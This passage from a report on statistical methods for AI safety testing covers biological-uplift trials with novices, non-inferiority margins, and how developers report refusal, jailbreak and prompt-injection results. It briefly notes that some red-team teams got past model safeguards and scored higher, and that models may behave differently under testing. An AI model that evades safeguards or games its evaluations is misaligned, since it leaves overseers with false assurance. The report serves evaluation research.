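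Participants received goals but no instructions. Three core tasks together modeled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The researchers registered completion of all three as the primary outcome before the trial began, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The success rates were:

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
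|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The one-sided p-value for the primary outcome was 0.759. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favorable to AI would occur about 76% of the time.

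#### The chance of detecting a doubling

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete all three tasks. About 75 people per group give 90% power to detect a difference that large. But their plan relied on 58.5% of the internet group succeeding at cloning, and only 18% did. So few people in either group completed all three tasks that the trial had far less power than planned.

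For a one-sided test at the 5% level, power is approximately

Φ(Δ/SE − 1.645),

where Δ is the true difference, SE is its standard error, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If AI doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, Δ would be 6.6 points and SE about 4.8 points, which gives a power of about 39%. The researchers used Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious with small counts, and its power is about 29%. (Their own figure is 36% for a doubling of the odds, a slightly smaller effect.) The trial would therefore probably have missed a doubling. Reaching 80% power would take about 250 people per group.

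Kaur's likelihood ratio shows that a nonsignificant result is only weak evidence against a doubling of the rate. Such a result had about a 71% chance of occurring if AI doubled the rate and a 98% chance if AI had no effect, so on its own it lowers the odds of a doubling by only about a quarter. The actual counts are stronger evidence because the AI group did slightly worse. They lower those odds by about 60%, if each hypothesis is paired with the baseline rate that fits it best.

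#### What the interval rules out

The 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points. It excludes both the 21.6-point increase in the researchers' plan and the 15-point increase, from 12% to 27%, that subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted. A doubling of the internet group's 6.6% completion rate is still within the interval, since adding 6.9 points gives 13.5%.

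The ratio of the two completion rates is even less certain, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That interval includes both the ratio of about 2.15 that the researchers had planned for and the 2.25 implied by the forecasters' figures. The trial therefore contradicts predictions of the absolute increase in novices' success with AI, but not predictions of the relative increase.

#### How the researchers read it

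Hong and colleagues conclude that AI models from mid-2025 did little to raise the share of novices who finished difficult laboratory work, although they see signs of a modest benefit. The claim of little effect fits the percentage-point difference between the groups' completion rates better than it fits the ratio of those rates.

Most of the evidence for a benefit comes from the other outcomes. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks and succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average. The cell culture result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059), and its interval includes increases of up to 28 points. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, it was significant (p = 0.025), though the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks.

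The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones.

After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. Active Site says the data give "some confidence there was not a large effect," and warns that one or two lucky participants could swing the main result. If two more people with AI had finished, the AI group would have had the higher completion rate, 7.8% to 6.6%.

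Luca Righetti, who had criticized OpenAI's tests of o1-preview, was a senior author of the trial and wrote for METR about its lessons. Righetti considers the trial informative because it surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk, but warns that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI in the real world. Their results depend on both what a model can do and how well people use it, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. But participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, which would make success easier for them than for a real attacker.

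### Three other trials

#### RAND's attack-planning exercise

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) tested planning rather than laboratory work. At the research institute RAND, 12 teams of three researchers played attackers and had seven weeks to write a plan. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two AI models from the summer of 2023. Experts in biology and security scored each plan for feasibility on a nine-point scale. The scores did not differ significantly between plans written with and without AI.

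Each team produces one plan, so the main comparison is between four plans and eight. With samples that small, an ordinary test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.9 standard deviations. The exercise could therefore reliably detect only very large effects, about as large as the average height difference between men and women, which is about two standard deviations.

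Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond what the models could assist with. They also wrote that they had not measured how far beyond, and that differences between teams probably mattered much more than access to AI. Because the exercise tested only planning, Walsh objects to the stronger conclusion that language models do nothing to make a biological attack by terrorists or other non-state groups more likely.

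Safeguards may also have hidden some uplift. According to Walsh, RAND added a team with extensive experience of language models partway through, after noticing that some teams were struggling to get past the models' safety features. The new team's plan scored almost twice as high as those of the corresponding teams. One team is very little evidence, and its members were also good at reading academic literature, which may have helped. Still, the result suggests that the other teams' scores partly reflected refusals and weak elicitation.

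#### The Los Alamos pilot

In the smallest of these trials, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no experience of such work to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model.

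On the first attempt, three people in the ChatGPT group completed the procedure, compared with one in the internet group. After those who had failed tried again, the totals were four and three. A laboratory test then confirmed the protein for three people in the ChatGPT group and two in the internet group. Someone could correctly report from the first attempt that ChatGPT tripled the success rate or that it made no statistically significant difference. With one success in the internet group, even four out of five in the ChatGPT group would not have been a significant difference.

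Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that the results are consistent with uplift, but that the trial couldn't show it well because the task was too easy for the internet group.

#### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

A fourth trial found a large effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Most of the researchers work at the data company Scale AI or the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio.

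That figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half, from about 5% to just over 17%. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices without it 5.1%, and experts without it 22.2%. The AI models alone often outscored the novices who used them, which means many participants were not getting the most out of the models.

The number of participants also makes the result look more widely applicable than it is. The same ten people took all the written tests, which make up six of the eight benchmarks, switching between working with AI and without it. Comparing each person with themselves reduces the number of people needed to detect an effect, but ten people, some of whom had experience testing language models, are a small basis for conclusions about novices in general.

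### Why the trials disagree

| Trial | Participants | AI models | Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 main teams of three | Two from summer 2023, with safeguards | Feasibility of a written plan | No significant difference | |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | ChatGPT o1 | Confirmed protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Several, mostly from 2025 | Accuracy on computer tasks | About 17% | About 5% |
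| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Several from mid-2025, without safety classifiers | All three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The age of the models could explain why RAND found less than later studies, but not why the last two trials disagree, since both included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. Refusals don't explain the disagreement well either. Hong and colleagues had the safety classifiers switched off, and 89.6% of the participants with AI in the other study gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards.

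The most likely explanation is the task, because a model can supply the answer to a written question, but a person in a laboratory also has to carry out the procedure and notice when something has gone wrong. In the Active Site trial, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task, and a novice may not recognize such errors.

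The benefit of AI also depends on what other resources people have. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, the exception was a long virology task for which participants received the key scientific paper. Scores were 53% with AI and 58% without it, which was not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the paper removed the need to search the literature, where AI might have helped most.

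Results for novices may not apply to people with more training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed and suggests that uplift may depend on what users already know. Experts in one field, for example, may use AI to fill gaps in a neighboring one. In OpenAI's GPT-4 study, described earlier, experts gained more than students. None of the four trials gave AI to trained biologists in a laboratory. Cybersecurity research has a similar gap. The UK government commissioned RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026) to study attackers below expert level.

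Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, doubt that the need for hands-on skill is as strong a barrier to misuse as these laboratory results suggest, and argue that safety assessments that rely on it may create a false sense of security. They point to a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb. His success shows that this barrier can fail, but not how often, and making explosives is a different skill from growing viruses. The Active Site trial partly supports their argument, because more than half of the novices without AI succeeded at cell culture, a skill that people usually learn from a teacher.

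### Testing whether uplift is small enough

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for uplift studies because people and circumstances vary too much. They would rather record in detail how AI changes what people do, which can reveal problems that a success rate does not show. In an early version of their study, for example, ChatGPT kept telling people to press a red button that did not exist. But a developer deciding whether a model needs safeguards also has to know how large the uplift could be.

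A standard trial assumes that the model adds nothing unless the data show otherwise. A non-inferiority trial reverses the burden of proof. Medical researchers use it to show that a new drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a stated margin. For AI, the developer would set the largest acceptable uplift, M, before the trial, and could claim that the model's uplift is acceptable only if the upper end of the confidence interval was below M. An equivalence trial also requires the lower end to be above −M, but this is unnecessary for safety because it doesn't matter if a model makes attackers much less successful.

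The upper end of the Active Site result's interval is 6.9 points, so the result would meet a margin of 10 points and fail a margin of 5. Nobody set a margin in advance, so the researchers cannot now choose 7 points and say the models passed.

#### A worked example

Suppose 6.6% of people without AI complete the task, as in the Active Site trial, and the model truly adds nothing. For an 80% chance that the upper end of the 95% interval falls below M, each group needs about

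(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / M²

people, where p is the completion rate. The results are:

| Largest acceptable uplift | Highest acceptable completion rate | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 16.6% | 97 | 194 |
| 5 points | 11.6% | 390 | 780 |
| 2 points | 8.6% | 2,400 | 4,800 |
| 1 point | 7.6% | 9,700 | 19,400 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of people needed. If the model has a small real effect, the trial has to be larger still. With a margin of 5 points and a true uplift of 2 points, each group needs about 1,220 people instead of 390.

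Researchers can reduce these sample sizes by measuring progress on a continuous scale instead of counting completions. With a margin of half a standard deviation, 63 people per group are enough. But they then have to explain what half a standard deviation of progress means for the danger, which is harder than explaining a completion rate.

A non-inferiority trial also gives the developer a reason to recruit more participants. A small sample makes "no significant difference" more likely in a standard trial, but in a non-inferiority trial it gives a wide interval, so the developer will probably fail to show that the uplift is acceptable.

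#### Passing for the wrong reason

A non-inferiority trial can still give false reassurance if the two groups perform alike for reasons unrelated to the model. Participants might ignore the AI, people in the internet group might secretly use it, staff might help everyone who gets stuck, or the task might be too hard. If nobody in either group had completed the Active Site tasks, the upper end of the interval would have been about 4.8 points. The trial would have met a 5-point margin without giving any evidence about the model's usefulness.

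To check whether a small trial can detect useful help, researchers could add a positive control, which is a third group given help that is known to work, such as an experienced tutor. If that group did no better than the internet group, the trial could not have detected useful help from the AI either, and the developer should not count the result as a pass.

### Who should set the margin

Statistics can show how many participants a trial needs for a given margin, but the acceptable margin depends on how many people might attempt an attack, how much harm one success would cause, and how closely the trial's tasks resemble a real attack. A margin of 5 percentage points would allow up to 50 more successes for every 1,000 people who tried, which might be tolerable for a minor crime but not for an attack with a pandemic virus.

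A developer has a commercial interest in a generous margin, so it should not have the final say. In drug trials, the company usually proposes the margin and the regulator can reject it. A government testing institute, advised by biosecurity experts, could likewise reject an AI developer's margin before anyone sees the results. Righetti urges developers to decide which trial results would trigger safeguards, and to build those safeguards before a trial shows they are urgent.

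The margin also needs a fixed baseline. If a developer compares each new model only with the previous one, five releases could each add 4 points and stay within a 5-point margin, yet add 20 points of uplift in total. Comparing every model with internet access alone avoids this.

Walsh notes that people will suspect a conflict of interest if companies pay for their own trials, but that independent researchers may not get access to unreleased or modified models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, helped fund the Active Site trial. It had a representative on the advisory board, and the researchers consulted it on parts of the design but gave it no authority over the trial.

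### The cost and hazards of larger trials

According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant. If costs rose in proportion to the number of participants, a trial with a 5-point margin would cost about $10 million and one with a 2-point margin about $60 million. Righetti says most of the costs are fixed, so the real increase should be smaller. Righetti considers staff the main obstacle, since the trial took four people more than a year.

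Large trials also take longer than the days or weeks developers usually have between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. Righetti therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster tests that developers run on each model. The proposal works only if a developer can tighten the safeguards after release, which rules out open-weight models.

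Larger trials also teach more people skills that could be misused. A trial with 4,800 participants would give thousands of novices weeks of practice at steps involved in making a virus. Hong and colleagues reduced this risk by using harmless materials and separating the tasks, so that nobody carried out a complete project. But such precautions make a trial less like a real attack, so it is harder to judge what the results mean for real attacks.

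Publishing the results creates an information hazard, a risk from spreading true information. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings could draw attention to how much AI helps people without training. They decided that hiding the evidence would do more harm, and published overall results without instructions that someone could misuse. Detailed records of where novices fail and which advice helps them overcome those failures would be more sensitive. Researchers could share those records only with a government institute, while publishing the margin, sample size and interval so that outsiders can check the conclusion.

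## What developers disclose and what reporting rules require

Readers can account for many of these errors if a developer publishes the right details about a test. Three reviews of benchmarks and developers' reports suggest that these details are often missing, but none estimates how many safety results are wrong.

### How complete published results are

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences. They narrowed 46,114 papers to 522 using keywords and an AI model, then had 29 experts read those and decide which qualified. Of the 445 papers, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

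The 16% figure covers benchmarks of every kind, only 8.1% of which measured alignment, and the sample ends in 2024. It also depends on the reviewers' judgment. For a random sample of 46 papers, a second reviewer answered the same questions, and agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes/no question, that means giving the same answer 76% of the time. If reviewers err equally often whatever the right answer is, each is wrong about 14% of the time. Correcting the 16% for that error rate, as for an AI judge, would leave only 3%. But spotting a statistical test is probably easier than answering the average question, such as whether a definition is contested, so the true share is likely to be closer to 16%.

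Yu and colleagues' review of 210 safety benchmarks is more relevant, although it counts fairness and privacy as part of safety. They searched conference papers and preprints by keyword, filtered the results by hand, and analyzed the benchmarks in batches until further batches showed no new patterns. That seemed to happen after 160 benchmarks, but they continued to 210 to make sure. A second team member checked each classification, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

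This method is good for finding kinds of problems but less suited to measuring how common they are, because the benchmarks are not a random sample. Of the 210 benchmarks, 79% rely on pass/fail proportions, but a standard confidence interval for that figure would not be valid. Yu and colleagues call their counts "indicative trends."

A pass/fail proportion can be adequate when published with a count and an interval. Two other findings are more revealing. Although 94% of the benchmarks acknowledged uncertainty, most did so with a disclaimer, and only 34% specified which risks they left out.

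Only Kaur looked at developers' own reports, nine documents covering OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, three generations of Claude, two of Gemini and two of Llama. Kaur found just one result in them that was reported with the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. Kaur does not identify the result, but Claude 2's failures on 4 of 328 prompts fit the description.

Kaur calls this review preliminary and does not describe rules for classifying results or a check by a second reader. The newest document it covers dates from May 2025, so the review is reasonable evidence that older reports left out basic counts, but weak evidence about current ones.

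### Good practice in recent system cards

A reader can check a system card for counts, confidence intervals, the unit of analysis, the number of attempts, the judge's error rates, the result of a positive control, and a decision threshold fixed in advance. Several results from 2026 do well on some of these.

Anthropic's refusal test for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a margin of error with each figure and separate results with and without a system prompt. If these are 95% margins for independent responses, a reader can work out the number of responses from

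n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin².

This calculation gives about 3,600 responses without the system prompt and 28,000 with it, but only 47 conversations for the longer exchanges about suicide and self-harm, where the model behaved appropriately 60% (±14) of the time. With a margin that wide, readers should not rely heavily on the 60% figure. But calculating the count requires a guess about what the margin means, so a developer should print the count next to the margin.

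When a report gives exact counts, readers can calculate the uncertainty themselves. The UK institute reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs on that simulated network, from which readers can calculate that its success rate there is at least 78%, with 95% confidence. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 set a good example for reporting repeated attempts by showing how prompt injection success grew between the first attempt and the 200th.

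OpenAI deserves credit for using an unfamiliar attacker model in half of GPT-6 Astra's jailbreak test and for warning readers of the model's card not to generalize from the test with decoy targets. Its description of a worse score on hateful content as "not statistically significant" was less helpful. If refusals fell from 95% to 93% on 500 prompts per model, for example, a developer could report a 2-point fall, with a 95% interval from a 4.9-point fall to a 0.9-point rise. This would show readers that a substantial deterioration was still possible.

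The other items on the list take more planning. When Anthropic says it grades conservatively, readers learn the likely direction of the judge's errors but not their size. A developer also has to translate a threshold such as "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background" into a test score before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, it can decide afterwards what counts as meaningful.

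### What reporting templates ask for

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields, which a developer would fill in for each model and each category of harm. Beyer and colleagues offer broader guidelines for research on attacks and defenses. Neither covers the whole list:

| Item | Kaur's template | Guidelines of Beyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | Exact numbers of failures and trials | Not covered |
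| Interval | Exact upper limit, and another adjusted for related prompts | Some measure of uncertainty |
| Unit of analysis | Prompt, attack campaign or repetition | One-try and many-try attacks kept apart |
| Attempts | Number of responses per prompt | Equal budgets or equal success rates when comparing attacks |
| Judge's errors | Not covered | Several judges, and some responses checked by hand |
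| Positive control | Success rate on a model known to be dangerous | Not covered |
| Decision threshold | Stated, with the costs and prior odds behind it | Not covered |
| Refusal of harmless requests | Not covered | Reported together with safety |

The last row matters because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score.

The template's most unusual field is for the claim that the test supports. For example, after a clean result on AdvBench, a developer could claim a tenfold reduction in the odds of danger for a common harm, but only an upper limit for a rare one.

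Developers already have the counts that the template asks for, but not everything else it requires, contrary to Kaur's claim that no field requires data a developer does not already have. To measure how well a test separates dangerous models from acceptable ones, a developer has to run it on both kinds, and Kaur admits that the rate for acceptable models is especially hard to estimate. The developer can use a cautious upper limit for that rate instead. For example, if an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and at most 30% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign divides the odds that a model is dangerous by at least 7.

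#### Implementation details and judges

Beyer and colleagues also ask researchers to document technical settings, because small differences change the results. They ran one automated attack on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable choices of prompt format, text filtering and numerical precision. The attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% when they left out the system message. If a developer reports a success rate without these settings, others will find it hard to tell whether a later difference comes from the model or the setup.

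Some researchers recommend scoring responses with several judges because the results can depend on the judge. On 5.3 million responses, the success rates from two popular judges differed by up to 25 percentage points, depending on the attack. They also suggest checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defense.

Checking a judge on 100 responses may reveal little about how often it misses harmful ones. If 5% of responses are harmful, a random sample of 100 will include about five. Even if the judge catches all five, it could still miss up to 45% of harmful responses in general (the 95% upper confidence limit). The tester can get more harmful examples from a version of the model without safeguards, although the judge may make different errors on those.

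#### A standard for chemical and biological tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes a more specialized standard, with 28 criteria in six categories for reporting chemical and biological tests. It includes model examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to assess published reports.

A poor test can still satisfy a reporting checklist. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for evaluation results, warns that developers may present complete documentation as evidence of quality. A developer could accurately fill in every field for a test of 10,000 bluntly worded prompts that almost any model would refuse.

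#### An example from the critics

Good reporting is difficult even for people who recommend it. To demonstrate their proposals, Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark on teenagers' mental health. They compared their AI judge with an expert on 30 items and reported 77% agreement. With so few items, the 95% confidence interval runs from 58% to 90%.

They also report that GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated burden of potential harm in conversations about suicide attempts is about 14 times that of Claude Sonnet 5, even though both models gave substandard responses 12.5% of the time. The burden estimate accounts for usage, and ChatGPT's assumed share of users is about 20 times Claude's, which more than explains the difference. The figure may be useful for deciding where improvements would help the most people, but it would badly mislead a reader who took it as a comparison of the two models' safety.

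### Official guidance and what is binding

Most official guidance is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft advises testers to report confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid claims that go beyond what a benchmark covers. The draft also warns that giving a model internet access during a test can let it look up the answers.

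NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators disclose their statistical assumptions and state whether a result describes the fixed set of questions or the wider population those questions represent. This distinction can change a conclusion, because two models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not in the wider population.

The same publication recommends a type of hierarchical model in which the chance of a correct answer depends on both the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty. This method gave more precise estimates for the wider population than simple averages did when tested on 22 AI models, but it required more assumptions. NIST's examples are tests of knowledge and reasoning. The method is less helpful for a clean safety result, because if no response is harmful, the verdicts don't show which prompts are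 riskier. The tester then has to use the upper limit of about 3/n or bring in outside information.

NIST is also working on uplift studies. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on a first draft until February 22, 2027. (SI presumably stands for superintelligence.)

Nine countries and the EU cooperate on testing through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which published *Best Practice*, advice for outside testers, in July 2026. *Best Practice* recommends using power analysis to judge whether a benchmark has enough questions. It also recommends checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample, and recording every change made to prompts or scoring while developing a test.

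These are sensible requests, but the document mainly covers automated capability tests. It leaves out refusal tests, jailbreak tests, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, uplift studies, and the interpretation of results. A developer could follow all its advice and still draw too strong a conclusion from a refusal test that found no failures.

#### The EU's code of practice

The EU comes closest to a binding rule. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) gives the Act's threshold for this category as 10²⁵ computing operations in training. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI describes one way to comply, and developers who do not sign it must meet the Act's obligations by other means.

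According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an appendix to the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means a result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test, such as a lenient judge. External validity means the result also holds in real use, and reproducibility means someone who repeats the test gets a similar result.

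Together, these requirements cover most of the errors that make models look too safe, but they are general principles that someone still has to turn into numbers. For example, they call for external validity without specifying how many languages a developer must test, and for reproducibility without specifying how many times to repeat a run. Templates like Kaur's could help a regulator decide whether a developer has met such a requirement.

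The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced AI models in August 2026. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not disclose the document, the metrics, or when companies would start using the framework. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether it addressed any of the errors covered in this report.

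### Objections to stricter reporting

#### Secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some tests secret. Published prompts can leak into training data, and detailed answers about weapons can help people who want to do harm. But developers often withhold more than these reasons justify. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* gives the example of a claim that a model refuses 99% of jailbreak variants. To evaluate it, outsiders would need the jailbreak prompts, the scoring rules and access to the tested version of the model, among other things. Typically, the developer provides neither the prompts nor the scoring rules.

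A developer can withhold the prompts and still publish how many there were, how many independent families they came from and how often the judge was wrong. None of these numbers helps an attacker much. Results for each attack method or language are more sensitive, because they can show where a model is weakest.

Developers could share such results privately with a government institute instead of publishing them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares three developers' reports with the STREAM standard, notes that several developers already share many details with outside organizations. It argues that more detailed public reports would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements. A private review can check one developer's result, but other researchers learn little from it about designing better tests.

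#### Cost and deadlines

Larger tests cost more, and outside testers often have small budgets. The International Network considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice. Yu and colleagues mark each item on their checklist as low, medium or high effort, and warn that demanding standards could widen the gap between rich and poor research groups.

Cost is a better argument against requiring large tests than against requiring clear reports. Publishing a count, an interval and the number of attempts costs almost nothing. Checking a judge on 200 responses, at two minutes each, takes one person about seven hours. A positive control can cost as much as the test itself, so a regulator might reasonably require one only when a developer relies on a model's failure in a test to rule out a serious danger.

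Release deadlines are a more serious problem for tests that need the finished model, especially large human trials. But before the model is finished, developers can set the threshold, calculate the sample size and run the positive control on an existing model. If they run out of time to check the judge, they can publish the result, disclose that the judge wasn't checked, and make a weaker claim.

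#### Progress with small and noisy tests

Beyer and colleagues give arguments against their own recommendations. Small datasets make research faster and cheaper, especially for academics, and one study showed convincingly with just 50 prompts that adaptive attacks work. A carefully chosen set of 100 questions can approximate a model's score on a general knowledge test of more than 15,000.

Both examples are sound, but neither shows that a small test can establish safety. If an attack succeeds on all 50 prompts, its success rate is at least 94%, with 95% confidence, which is more than enough to show that a model is vulnerable. If it fails on all 50, the result is equally precise, but the success rate could still be as high as 5.8%, so the test cannot show that harm is rarer than 1 in 1,000. The 100 selected questions estimate an average, and even a good estimate of an average can miss rare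 failures entirely.

Beyer and colleagues also point out that machine learning has advanced despite flawed measurements, which suggests that imperfect tests don't prevent progress. Image generators, for example, improved rapidly while researchers were criticizing the usual metrics for bias and for disagreeing with human perception.

The argument is persuasive for research as a whole but not for a decision about one model. Suppose a noisy test correctly identifies the better of two safety methods 60% of the time. Over 100 independent choices, researchers have a 97% chance of being right more often than wrong, so the field will probably improve. A developer who uses the same test once, to choose which of two models to release, has a 40% chance of choosing the less safe one. If that model is open-weight, the developer cannot recall it, while researchers can correct a mistake in a later paper.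 Even across many studies, repetition does not remove a bias that most of them share, such as a popular judge's tendency to overlook harm in stories.

Another objection is that better statistics would distract from a deeper problem, which is that models may adapt their behavior to tests. Beyer and colleagues note that if models do this, researchers may need to study their internals instead of judging their outputs. Those methods would still need careful reporting, because a tool that looks for deception in a model's internal activity needs a known false positive rate and a positive control.
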